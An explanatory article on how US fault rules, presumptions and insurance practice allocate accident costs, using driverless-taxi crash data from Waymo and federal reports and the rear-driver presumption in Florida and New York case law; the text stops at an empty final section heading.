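# How fault rules shift costs when AI changes the pattern of accidents

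## Fault, presumptions and who pays after an accident

A driverless taxi is carrying a passenger when its software brakes hard for a plastic bag. The driver behind, who is following a little too closely, runs into it. Someone has to bear the cost of the taxi's new bumper and sensors, months of treatment for the driver's neck injury, and the passenger's sprained wrist.

In the United States, negligence law usually determines who pays after an accident. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. It is part of tort law, the civil law under which an injured person can claim money from whoever wronged them. The states make most of this law. Congress has passed no liability statute for self-driving cars, according to *Self-Driving Vehicles*, an overview by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Courts and insurers therefore apply rules that judges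 and legislators wrote with human drivers in mind. Rules written for people likewise apply when software helps to diagnose patients or carries out tasks on someone's behalf. Road accidents are the best place to study who pays, because they make up a majority of US tort claims and three-quarters of all personal-injury liability payouts, according to *Two Roads Diverge for Civil Recourse Theory* (Robinette, 2013).

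### What a claimant has to prove

The four elements of a negligence claim are duty, breach, causation and damages. Every driver owes a duty of care to other road users, so duty is seldom in dispute. Breach means driving less carefully than a reasonable driver would have in the same circumstances, and most arguments after a crash are about this. The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026) quotes Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, who observes that a reasonable driver slows down in bad weather, so a driver who fails to adjust to a hazard may be at fault for that alone. Causation means that the breach contributed to the harm, so the small gap behind the taxi matters only if a longer one would have prevented the collision or made it less severe. Damages are the losses, such as repair bills, medical bills, lost wages and pain.

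The claimant, the person seeking the money, has the burden of proof on all four, which in a civil case means showing that each is more likely true than not. Lawyers split this burden into two parts. The burden of production requires the claimant to present enough evidence for a jury to consider the point at all, and the burden of persuasion requires the claimant to convince the jury once the evidence is in. A claimant who does not meet the burden of production loses before the jury deliberates.

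Under a presumption, once a party proves some basic fact, the court treats a further fact as true unless the other side answers with evidence. In many states, proof that one vehicle hit another from behind creates a presumption that the driver behind was negligent (the rear-driver presumption). Under the Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301*, the opponent must produce evidence from which reasonable minds could conclude that the presumed fact is false. If the opponent produces nothing, the court must treat that fact as proved. The burden of persuasion stays with the party who had it originally. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" view because the presumption disappears once the opponent produces adequate evidence.

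Some states give presumptions more force. In North Dakota the opponent of a presumption must disprove the presumed fact, and the commentary published by the North Dakota Courts acknowledges that this is a stronger effect than under the federal rule. Florida has presumptions of both kinds, according to Florida Justice, a lawyer's guide to the evidence code. The difference matters most when the evidence is thin or evenly balanced. Suppose the driver behind the taxi has only a recollection that it stopped for no reason. In Idaho that testimony may be enough to remove the presumption, and the taxi company must then persuade the jury in the ordinary way. Where the presumption also shifts the burden of persuasion, an undecided jury must find against the driver.

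### When more than one party is at fault

Both sides in the taxi crash were arguably at fault, and the effect on compensation depends on the state. Under contributory negligence, the old common-law rule, a claimant with any fault recovers nothing. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still apply it, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart with revisions up to June 2026. Since 2016, the District has exempted pedestrians and cyclists from the rule.

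Elsewhere juries compare the parties' fault in percentages. Under pure comparative negligence, a claimant's recovery is reduced by the claimant's own percentage of fault, however high that is. Modified comparative negligence applies the same reduction, but a claimant whose fault reaches a set level recovers nothing. That level is 50% in ten states and 51% in another twenty-five, so a claimant who is exactly 50% at fault recovers nothing in the first group but can still recover half in the second. South Dakota has its own rule, which allows recovery only if the claimant's negligence was slight.

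Fewer states now use pure comparative negligence. Florida abandoned it in 2023, Louisiana at the start of 2026, and New York in May 2026 for injury suits over motor accidents. The National Law Review's *New York's 2026 Tort Reform* (2026) describes the New York change as the biggest in that state's package. Ten states generally keep the pure rule, including New York for other kinds of case. The difference already matters for driverless taxis, because a driver who is mostly to blame for hitting one can recover some damages in Phoenix or San Francisco but none in Miami. The argument for barring recovery above a threshold of fault is that past some point people are responsible for their own harm. Engstrom replies that any threshold is arbitrary, and that a tiny difference in fault can decide whether someone gets a substantial award or nothing. This objection is stronger if, as insurers' practice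 suggests, nobody can measure fault that finely.

The passenger with the sprained wrist did nothing wrong, so none of these reductions applies. Under joint and several liability, she may collect her whole award from any one of the liable defendants, who must then try to recover the others' shares. The rule protects her if the driver has little insurance, but a wealthy company can end up paying far more than its own percentage of fault. New York's 2026 changes left the rule in place. According to JTNY Law (2026), a New York law practice's commentary, motor-vehicle defendants with a low share of fault remain liable for the whole award. Other states have softened the rule or dropped it. Connecticut allows a court to divide the share of a defendant who cannot pay among the remaining defendants in proportion to their fault.

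### Claims against the product

In a negligence claim against a driver, a jury compares the driver's conduct with that of a reasonable driver, but the taxi has no driver. The driver behind can still allege negligence by the company that runs the taxis, for instance if it sent them out in weather they were not designed for. The other route is product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective. Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, describe the three recognised kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a badly assembled sensor. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, present in every unit, and they expected this kind to matter most for driverless cars. Product liability is strict in principle,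 meaning that the maker is liable even if it was not careless. In practice, Marchant and Lindor point out, courts have brought reasonableness back into it, so outside manufacturing defects the two kinds of claim have become more alike. They still differ in cost, because most product suits over cars need several expert witnesses, whereas a claim against a driver usually needs only the facts of the crash.

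### What happens to an ordinary claim

Few crashes are resolved by applying the full doctrine above. If the police come to the scene, their report is normally the first document to classify the drivers by fault. *How you can reduce your risk* (Science Serving Society, 2004), a chapter from a book on traffic safety, explains that police generally record each driver as "at fault" or "not at fault", and that "at fault" implies some breach of traffic law. The drivers then notify their insurers, whose claims adjusters decide what the claim is worth.

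The classic study of how adjusters do this is the sociologist H. Laurence Ross's *Settled Out of Court* (1970), which drew on interviews with 67 adjusters and supervisors at three insurers, about thirty days of following adjusters on their rounds, and 2,216 injury claims that one of the companies had closed. Ross found that adjusters asked who had broken a rule of the road, and hardly ever what a reasonable driver would have done. They filed crashes under headings such as rear-enders, red-light cases and stop-sign cases. Their supervisors pressed them above all to close files quickly, and the quickest way to do that was to pay something. So most claimants with provable losses recovered, even though contributory negligence was then the law in nearly every state and, strictly applied, would have defeated most of their claims. Robinette, who retells the study at length, takes it as evidence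 that fault matters much less in car claims than tort theory supposes. But Ross also found that insurers paid less on claims where they thought liability was doubtful.

Ross's files date from 1962, but the habit has lasted. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Future of Auto Insurance* (Stanley, Grisé and Anderson, 2020), a RAND study partly funded by insurers, describes car-accident law as a large administrative system that insurers run by rules of thumb, such as the rule that the car that rear-ends another is always at fault. Massachusetts has put such rules in writing. Under the Massachusetts Division of Insurance's *211 CMR 74.00* (2017), insurers must presume that a driver was more than 50% at fault in any of nineteen circumstances, including hitting the rear of another vehicle, unless the evidence shows otherwise. Braking for no reason is not on the list, although a broader entry covers a driver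 whose manoeuvre makes other vehicles collide, even if the driver's own vehicle touches none of them. The human driver in the taxi crash fits the rear-end entry as written, even though the vehicle in front had no driver.

When adjusters do assign percentages of fault, the figures are less reliable than they look. PropertyCasualty360 (2011), a trade publication, cited a consultancy's study of four large insurers in which adjusters lacked confidence in the percentages they gave. PropertyCasualty360 (2012) attributed a record number of disputes between insurers to adjusters' freedom to choose their own standard of good driving. *Personal Bias in Automobile Claims Settlement*, a statistical analysis of claims from 1997, suggests that adjusters are also biased, since they assigned more fault to women and to young and elderly drivers after controls for actual fault. Under a modified comparative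 rule, the percentage can determine whether a claimant is paid at all.

The insurer then generally offers what a jury might award, less a discount for the chance that the claimant would lose. Ross found that in smaller cases adjusters simply multiplied the medical bills, and this is still roughly true. The Insurance Research Council (2026), which insurers fund, examined more than 7.4 million injury claims that ended in payment between mid-2017 and mid-2022. Claimants under bodily-injury cover, the part of a policy that pays people whom the policyholder has hurt, received about two dollars for each dollar of medical bills. Their average payment rose from roughly $14,000 to more than $20,000.

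Insurers often reach a second settlement that the drivers never see. If the fleet operator's insurer has paid for the taxi's repairs, it takes over the operator's claim and seeks the money from the other driver's insurer, a process called subrogation. Insurers usually take disagreements over fault at this stage to arbitration rather than to court. Stanley and colleagues think subrogation is likely to play a significant part in moving costs to the makers of automated vehicles, with insurers paying victims as they do now and then claiming against the manufacturer. This is plausible for serious injuries but harder to believe for a damaged bumper and a stiff neck, because expert evidence about software could easily cost more than the claim.

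Lawsuits have become more common, but trials have not. The share of claimants who sued rose from 10% to 18% over the five years of Insurance Research Council data, and nearly half of all claimants had a lawyer by the end. These are shares of paid claims, so they leave out people whom insurers turned away. Filing suit is still mostly a step in bargaining. In a 1970 federal study of claimants whom insurers had paid, a third had sued, 3% had started a trial and 1% had obtained a verdict. According to the Insurance Research Council's *Estimating The Value of Increased Litigation* (2025), half of the motor-vehicle suits filed in federal courts from 2014 to 2023 settled and 7% ended in judgment. Federal courts hear only a small and probably unrepresentative part of these cases, but no one has comparable figures for all the state courts. For most people, then, the outcome depends in practice on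 the adjuster's rule of thumb.

### Driverless cars and driver assistance

Who counts as the driver depends on the kind of automation. The engineering body SAE International grades vehicles from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where the system can drive anywhere. Here, "driverless car" means a Level 4 vehicle, which needs no human driver within set limits, such as a mapped city area. "Driver assistance" means Level 2, where the system steers and brakes but a human must supervise. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over when the system signals.

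This distinction determines who a claim is first made against. If the car that braked for the plastic bag had been a private car using driver assistance, the person at the wheel would legally have been its driver, and the claim would have gone to that person's insurer as usual. The taxi has only a passenger, so any fault for the braking has to fall on a company. Marchant and Lindor reasoned that removing the driver would make the manufacturer, or another firm in the chain, liable for a larger proportion of the remaining crashes. Their prediction covers crashes in which the automated vehicle was at fault, not crashes like the one with the plastic bag, where the established categories place fault with the human driver behind.

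Tort law adapts to machines in the long run. Gifford (2018), in *Steam Locomotives, Autonomous Vehicles, and Accident Compensation*, argues that waves of technological change explain its most important transformations, from the rise of negligence in the age of steam to workers' compensation. Such changes take time, and meanwhile adjusters still assign fault using categories they drew up for crashes between two human drivers. Suppose software has fewer of the crashes for which it is blamed under those categories, and someone else is blamed for a larger share of the rest. The total cost of accidents could then fall while human drivers' share of it rose, even if no legislature changed the law.

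## How crash patterns change when software drives

Whether human drivers end up with a larger share of accident costs depends on which crashes software prevents. The rate and the share of a crash type are easy to confuse. The rate is the number of such crashes per million miles driven, and the share is the percentage of all crashes that are of that type. Because shares add up to 100%, if software avoids nearly all of its crashes at junctions, every other type makes up a larger share of the remaining crashes, even types that have become rarer. A driverless fleet can therefore have a large share of rear-end crashes but fewer of them per mile than human drivers have. Shares are easier to obtain because anyone can calculate them from crash reports, whereas rates also require the fleet's mileage.

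Crash rates are also hard to compare because companies must report more crashes than human drivers do. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025 this covered any physical contact, however slight. Human drivers report much less, and over half of US crashes in 2019 were never reported to the police. Comparing every contact a fleet reports with police records of human crashes will therefore make the software look far worse than it is.

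### Crash rates per mile

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with the reporting problem by reading each report. Their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, began with 1,692 federal filings from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates or updates, so the filings covered only 977 separate incidents. The researchers were left with 736 after excluding incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car.

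For each incident, three reviewers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no prominent company name. At least two had to agree, and they discussed any incident on which no two did. They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents, or 22%, and counted every maybe, which makes the software look worse. The judgement is subjective, but it tracked police involvement, which the federal reports mentioned in 68% of the incidents marked yes and 16% of those marked no.

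Only Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Its cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers compared them with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas and years, over about 222 billion miles. They left freeways out of the human figures because driverless Waymos did not yet drive on them.

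| Crash type | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Change in rate | Share of human drivers' crashes | Share of Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 0.43 | 0.04 | −91% | 11% | 3% |
| Hit from behind by another vehicle | 0.43 | 0.26 | −40% | 11% | 20% |
| Side-on or at an angle | 1.18 | 0.46 | −61% | 29% | 36% |
| Sideswipe | 0.77 | 0.18 | −77% | 19% | 14% |
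| No other vehicle involved | 0.54 | 0.08 | −85% | 13% | 6% |
| All crashes | 4.06 | 1.28 | −68% | 100% | 100% |

The top two rows cover rear-end crashes between two vehicles. Human drivers have the same rate in both because every such crash has one striking and one struck vehicle. Waymo's cars had two crashes in the top row and 13 in the second. Rear-end crashes of all kinds, including pile-ups, made up 31% of crashes for human drivers and 30% for Waymo, but the software's role in them differed.

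In the row for cars hit from behind, the share of crashes nearly doubled while the rate per mile fell by 40%. Driverless cars in this sample had fewer rear-end crashes per mile, both as the striking car and as the car hit, but someone who had only the crash reports could easily conclude that they cause rear-end crashes.

The size of the 40% fall is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that the data can reasonably support, runs from 35% to 103% of the human rate, so it includes both a large improvement and none. For hitting other vehicles, the interval runs from 2% to 37%, so that reduction is secure even though it is based on two crashes. The overall reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than human drivers', based on two crashes.

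### The mix of crashes across all operators

Researchers without mileage data can still compare the mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) does this for every company that files federal reports on automated driving systems (ADS). It covers 2,450 incidents up to August 2026, but compares only the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with human drivers' crashes, because the benchmark, a national sample of police-reported crashes, ends in 2024. A language model sorted the written accounts of the incidents into the crash types used in that sample. Jang then applied two tests of whether a crash was serious enough to count, one based on injuries, tows and airbags and the other on whether a reasonable person would likely report it to the police, and accepted only the differences that held under both.

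Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, had between 0.23 and 0.46 times the share they have among human drivers, and single-vehicle crashes had between 0.19 and 0.56 times. The single-vehicle result is firmer because Jang could check the model's sorting against coded fields in the reports, which have no such field for turning crashes. When Jang counted every crash involving a left turn or U-turn as an upper limit, the difference shrank, and it disappeared once Jang reweighted the human sample to match the conditions in which the driverless cars operated.

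Jang studied rear-end crashes with a method called quasi-induced exposure, which treats the vehicles that get hit as a rough sample of the vehicles on the road. The number of times a fleet is struck can then stand in for its missing mileage. Dividing the number of times the fleet strikes others by that number gives its tendency to cause rear-end crashes. The ratio is exactly 1 for human drivers, and it was 0.121, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23, for automated vehicles running without a driver on board. In the insurers' study, Waymo's vehicles rear-ended others twice and were rear-ended 13 times, which gives a similar ratio of 0.15.

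Jang acknowledges a weakness in this method. If the software drives in a way that makes rear-end crashes more likely, other drivers will hit the fleet's cars more often than its mileage would predict, and the ratio will come out too low. But the error would have to be very large to matter. If odd braking had doubled how often other drivers hit these cars, the corrected ratio would still be only about 0.24.

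The most distinctive finding is that the automated cars were stationary much more often than human-driven vehicles when another vehicle hit them. In crashes between vehicles going straight on crossing roads, the automated one was stationary 20% of the time, against 0.4% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. The figures were 65% and 6% in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, and 42% and 5% where one vehicle turned into another's path.

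Part of the change in crash patterns comes from the cars' use as taxis. NHTSA staff classified 1,493 crashes up to June 2025 by hand. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) reports that among driverless cars hit in same-direction sideswipes, 43% were stopped and another 24% were picking up passengers. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026), which uses the same data, quotes reports of riders who opened a door into the path of a passing car. Taxis with human drivers have such crashes too, but the benchmark consists mostly of ordinary cars, which have fewer of them.

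Adjusters' rules of thumb favour a stationary car, unless it stopped where it should not have.

### Figures to mid-2026

Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. Its cars were in about 180 crashes in which anyone reported an injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 the company estimates average human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same streets. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and two single-vehicle injury crashes, against 72. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes against an expected 169, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

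That 48% combines crashes in which the Waymo hit another vehicle with those in which another vehicle hit the Waymo, and the two types probably changed by very different amounts. The human figure counts vehicles, so about half of the 169, or 85, would have been struck from behind. If Jang's ratio of 0.121 holds for Waymo's injury crashes, another driver hit the Waymo in about 79 of the 88, and the Waymo hit another vehicle in about nine. On this estimate, almost all of the improvement comes from Waymos hitting other vehicles less often, and other drivers run into Waymos nearly as often as they run into one another.

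The same calculation for front-to-rear crashes that set off an airbag gives about 30 Waymos struck, against an expected 29 or so. The estimate is rough because it uses a ratio from an earlier period and several operators. It still falls within the insurers' interval, which extended to no reduction, and it is a reason to treat their 40% reduction as the optimistic end of what is likely. Both methods put the reduction in hitting others at about 90%.

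Waymo's benchmark is open to question. It assumes that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27 for the wider urban area, which includes Oakland. Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its taxis work, and corrects for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Both adjustments are defensible, and both raise the human crash rate that the software is compared with. In both comparisons, Waymos have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, but the reduction is about 76% on the insurers' figures and 90% on the company's.

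An outside review of individual crashes found a similar pattern. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI, examines the 78 driverless Waymo crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In one of those 48, a motorcyclist ran into a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, was thrown into the path of another car, and died.

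Other road users also caused most of the other 30 crashes. In twelve, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction, and in twelve more someone crashed into a moving one. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and in four the blame was mixed or unclear. The writers found only one crash in which a moving Waymo ran into someone and might plausibly have been at fault, a low-speed collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica. They thought almost all of the company's other possible mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. Waymo wrote the accounts they relied on, although it is hard to slant a basic fact like which vehicle hit which.

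### Does cautious driving cause rear-end crashes?

Since the early test fleets, people who work on driverless cars have suspected that software brakes too readily and that drivers behind it cannot react in time. In a 2017 paper that Jang summarises, Favarò and colleagues analysed the crash reports that companies testing in California filed between September 2014 and March 2017. Most of the crashes were rear-end collisions in which another driver hit the test car, usually when it was stopped or nearly stopped. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) cites a later study in which test vehicles were more vulnerable to rear-end crashes in autonomous mode than in conventional mode, and an early comparison in which self-driving test cars had a higher crash rate than ordinary vehicles.

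These results are weak evidence now. California required a report of any damage, however small, so comparing those reports with police-reported human crashes makes the test cars look more crash-prone. In 2017, Teoh and Kidd counted only the police-reportable crashes of Google's test cars and found a crash rate 64% below that of human drivers. The cars and their supervision have also changed. In the early tests a person sat at the wheel, ready to take over.

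A larger study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), again as Jang describes it, matched 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles under similar conditions. Automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most conditions, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning. This evidence is indirect because the sample mixes driverless cars with cars using driver assistance, and neither exception measures braking.

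Jang offers another test of whether software makes rear-end crashes more likely by stopping when other drivers do not expect it to. If it did, self-driving cars should be stationary at impact unusually often in these crashes, as they are in side and junction crashes. But they were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles hit from behind. Jang concludes that the data show no sign of the bias.

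This comparison cannot rule out sudden braking as a cause. A car that brakes hard for no reason may well be hit while it is still slowing, and it then counts as moving. Software-driven cars were moving in 48% of these crashes and human-driven ones in 35%, as we would expect if sudden braking contributed. The difference could also have other explanations, such as the kinds of street the taxis use.

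The federal classification is more useful here because it separates slowing from moving steadily. Of the 256 driverless cars hit from behind, Wiacek reports that 78% were stopped, 13% were travelling at a lower constant speed and 9% were decelerating. Wiacek includes the trivial bumps that Jang leaves out, which probably explains the higher proportion of stopped cars. The 9% comes to about two dozen crashes in four years. Some of the stopped cars may also have braked sharply a moment before, so the number of crashes that involved braking could be higher.

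The newsletter's review of serious crashes supports the same conclusion. Of the 48 Waymos hit from behind, 24 were waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, and one was in a line of stopped cars. It is hard to see what the software could have done differently in those 25 crashes. Of the other 23 Waymos, 13 were moving, six were yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, and four had stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger. If driving style contributed to any of the 48 crashes, it was most likely among these 23. Understanding AI identified a couple of crashes that may have followed unneeded braking.

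The evidence suggests that other drivers do not run into Waymos more often per mile than they run into each other, or at least no study with a usable mileage figure has found that they do. Unneeded stops may still cause some crashes while the rest of the software's driving prevents others, which an average crash rate would not show. To find out, a researcher would need the companies' records of how hard, how often and why the cars brake, and would then have to compare crashes after unneeded stops with crashes after ordinary ones.

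A simpler explanation for why rear-end crashes have fallen less than the others is that a driver can avoid hitting the car in front by keeping a safe distance, but can do much less about the car behind. Waymo found the same asymmetry when it simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other party. Waymo did the reconstructions itself, but the gap between the roles is about what one would expect of a careful driver sharing the road with careless ones.

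### How far the figures apply

Nearly everything above is about Waymo. When Jang counted as driverless only the incidents whose reports listed no operator of any kind, 455 of the 456 were Waymo's. Including cars with a remote operator adds mainly Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that ended its driverless service in October 2023. In the insurers' sample, T-bone crashes made up 29% of Cruise's driverless crashes, compared with 17% of Waymo's, and front-to-rear crashes made up 17% of Cruise's, compared with 30% of Waymo's. Cruise drove mostly on slow streets in San Francisco, so location explains some of the difference. With Waymo left out, Jang's striking ratio for the remaining operators is similar, at 0.143, but the interval runs from zero to 0.45.

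Other companies' crash rates are unknown because they publish little or no mileage, and some also hide the crash details. Understanding AI notes that Tesla redacts almost everything of substance from its federal reports, including the account of what happened. China has large driverless fleets, but its government releases no crash data. Raw counts from before and after June 2025 aren't comparable either, because the federal reporting rules changed that month to raise the threshold for minor damage.

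Empty cars complicate the injury figures. Of the 64 Waymos in the insurers' sample, 31 had nobody on board to be injured. Among the empty cars, 81% of crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% among the occupied ones. Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent gap in crash severity between automated and human-driven vehicles to empty cars. Having nobody on board protects people who would otherwise have been in the car, but it doesn't show how well the software drives. It also changes who can bring a claim. When someone runs into the back of an empty taxi, the only people likely to be hurt are in the vehicle behind, whose driver is presumed to be at fault.

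Teoh and colleagues point out that the human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and they defend it as a picture of how people really drive. Negligence law instead compares a driver with a reasonable one, who is sober and paying attention. A fleet that crashes 68% less often than the average driver may therefore be only a little better than a reasonable driver, and in a particular crash it may have driven worse.

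## The presumption against the driver who hits from behind

In most of the serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, so a claim involving a driverless car is likely to start with the rear-driver presumption. Anyone who relies on it has to prove only that one vehicle ran into the back of another that was stopped or slowing down, not that the driver behind was speeding, tailgating or looking at a phone.

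The driver behind must then give an explanation for the collision that is consistent with careful driving, such as brakes that failed without warning. If the driver has none, the judge settles the issue without the jury, either by summary judgment before the trial or by a directed verdict during it. If the driver has a plausible explanation, the jury hears the evidence and decides who was careless.

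All of this concerns how the driver behind was driving. The driver in front may have been careless too, and most of the important cases are about what happens when both drivers were careless.

### Why courts presume fault

The main justification is about evidence. A driver hit from behind while waiting at a light usually has no idea why, and so would have trouble proving breach and causation, according to the District Court of Appeal of Florida's *Jefferies v. Amery Leasing, Inc* (1997). The driver behind is much better placed to explain, which is why Florida's Supreme Court has said that the presumption "arises out of necessity." A simpler justification is that the driver behind chooses the gap. Drivers in New York must keep a reasonably safe distance and speed when approaching another vehicle from the rear, according to FindLaw's text of *Reyes Martinez v. Colonna*, a 2024 appeal ruling.

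When the car in front is driverless, the argument about the gap still holds, but the argument from evidence, that the front party needs help with its proof, largely does not. The car's cameras and other sensors record the traffic around it, and the operator can usually reconstruct the collision in detail. Waymo's crash reports to the federal regulator give the lanes, the order of the vehicles and sometimes timings in seconds. The driver behind knows why they failed to stop in time but cannot know why the software braked.

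A court could require the operator to produce its recordings before the operator can rely on the presumption, though none seems to have done so. The lack of such a requirement may not matter much at trial, because the presumption gives way once there is evidence. It matters more when insurance adjusters settle claims, because they apply the rule of thumb and may never see the recordings.

### Florida

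Florida's appeal courts adopted the presumption in 1958, in *McNulty v. Cusack*, when contributory negligence was still the law there. A rear driver with no explanation for the crash therefore owed the front driver damages and could claim nothing for their own injuries, however badly the front driver had behaved. In 1973 the state Supreme Court replaced contributory negligence with pure comparative negligence, and the lower courts had to work out what the presumption now proved.

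*Edward M. Chadbourne, Inc. v. Van Dyke*, a 1991 appeal, concerned a collision with a road roller. The jury put 70% of the fault on the defendant, whose roller was in front, and 30% on the driver behind. The defendant argued that the presumption required the court to put all the fault on her. The appeal court refused because the presumption covered only her negligence and didn't settle whether the roller's operator had also been negligent.

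The court in *Jefferies* took the same view six years later, but it did not help the driver, Jefferies. He was driving about 60 miles per hour on a wet, unlit interstate at night when he came up behind a tractor-trailer that he thought was moving at 10 or 15. The trucker swore he had been slowing for a weigh station with his turn signal on. Jefferies could not remember whether the truck was showing any lights, and he had no other evidence against its driver, so the ruling in the trucker's favour stood. A motorist who runs into a driverless car and can say only that it was going strangely slowly is in much the same position.

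The court also discussed abrupt stops. Under an earlier decision, *Pierce v. Progressive American Insurance Co.*, an abrupt stop rebuts the presumption only if it comes at a time and place where the following driver would not reasonably anticipate it.

In 2009 a different Florida district court broke with this line of cases. It held that rear drivers could recover nothing unless they proved they were not negligent at all, which amounted to contributory negligence for rear-end crashes alone. The state Supreme Court overturned that decision in 2012 and explained why in a companion case, *Birge v. Charron*.

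Crystal Charron was a passenger on a motorcycle that was following Warren Birge's car through Sanford in February 2007. By her account, Birge was driving at 35 miles per hour on a road clear of traffic and signals when he slammed on his brakes for no objective reason. The motorcyclist, who had been following at a reasonable distance, swerved or braked to avoid the car, and the motorcycle flipped and threw Charron onto the road. The witnesses disagreed sharply about what happened. The trial judge held that Charron could not rebut the presumption against the motorcyclist she was riding with, so he did not let a jury decide between the accounts.

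The Supreme Court sent the case to a jury. It reasoned that Florida law presumes the rear driver's negligence was the *sole* proximate cause of the crash, meaning the only cause that counts in law. Evidence that the front driver was negligent contradicts that, even if the rear driver was careless too. Once a party produces such evidence, the presumption vanishes, leaving only an inference that the jury may draw or ignore.

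In *Cevallos v. Rideout* (2012), the Supreme Court of Florida overturned a lower court's 2009 ruling. On the evidence most favourable to Maria Cevallos, Keri Anne Rideout was talking on a phone while driving at 45 miles per hour over a hill in moderate to heavy traffic, and she ran into a car that had stopped on the far slope. Cevallos was four car lengths behind and had slowed to 35 as she neared the top, but she could not avoid Rideout's car, which had stopped abruptly. The trial judge directed a verdict against Cevallos because she was the rear driver. The Supreme Court held that a jury should have compared the two women's fault.

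*Birge* resembles the case of a driverless taxi that brakes for a plastic bag. If a following driver in Florida testifies that the taxi stopped hard on an open road and that they had left a sensible gap, that is probably enough to get past the presumption. Someone still has to show that the braking was negligent or the software defective, which is harder with no driver to cross-examine. The decision also helps rear drivers less than it did in 2012. The court relied on a statute under which a claimant's own fault reduced an award without barring it, but since 2023 a claimant who is mostly to blame has recovered nothing.

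### New York

New York courts have been more favourable to the driver in front, at least on whether the driver behind is liable at all. The New York Appellate Digest's *Defendant's Allegation Plaintiff's Vehicle Stopped Suddenly for No Apparent Reason* (2026) summarises a May 2026 appeal ruling in which the rear driver claimed that the car ahead had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, with nothing slowing or stopping in front of it. The court held that this was no defence to liability and gave the front driver judgment on that point without a trial. A jury could still find that the sudden stop was negligent and reduce the front driver's damages because of it.

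This two-stage treatment became possible in 2018. Until then, a New York claimant who wanted judgment on liability before trial generally had to show that they were free of fault. The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, dropped that requirement in *Rodriguez v. City of New York*, a case about a sanitation worker injured in a city garage. *Reyes Martinez v. Colonna* shows the effect on rear-end crashes. The front driver swore that he had been stopped at an intersection for 20 to 30 seconds when the other vehicle hit him, but the other side said he had stopped suddenly for no reason. The front driver won on liability anyway, and the appeal court left the dispute over his stop for the trial on comparative fault.

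So the same testimony has different effects in the two states. Suppose the taxi company sues the following driver for the cost of a new bumper and sensors. In Florida, credible evidence that the taxi stopped for no reason removes the presumption, and the jury may find that the driver was not negligent. In New York, the driver is liable, and the jury decides only how much to reduce the damages. The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, since in either state the jury will probably assign each side a percentage of the fault. But New York's rule gives the company a judgment early in the case, which helps it in settlement talks.

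In New York, however, the front driver can still be liable. The New York Court of Appeals' *Tutrani v. County of Suffolk* (2008) is a strong precedent for a claim against a driver whose car was not hit. A police officer was driving on the service road of the Long Island Expressway in the morning rush hour. While changing lanes, he slowed abruptly from about 40 miles per hour to 1 or 2. Pamela Tutrani, directly behind him, braked hard and stopped half a car length from his car. Seconds later another driver ran into the back of hers.

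The jury blamed the officer and the last driver equally. An intermediate court threw out the officer's half, reasoning that Tutrani had managed to stop, so the officer could not have caused the crash. The Court of Appeals reversed that ruling because the jury could rationally have blamed the officer, and it sent the case back to the intermediate court to consider the remaining issues. Drivers on a busy highway expect traffic to keep moving, and a near stop in a travel lane creates a foreseeable danger that someone further back will not brake in time. The last driver's negligence was part of what made the stop dangerous, so it did not excuse the officer.

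### What a following driver should expect of software

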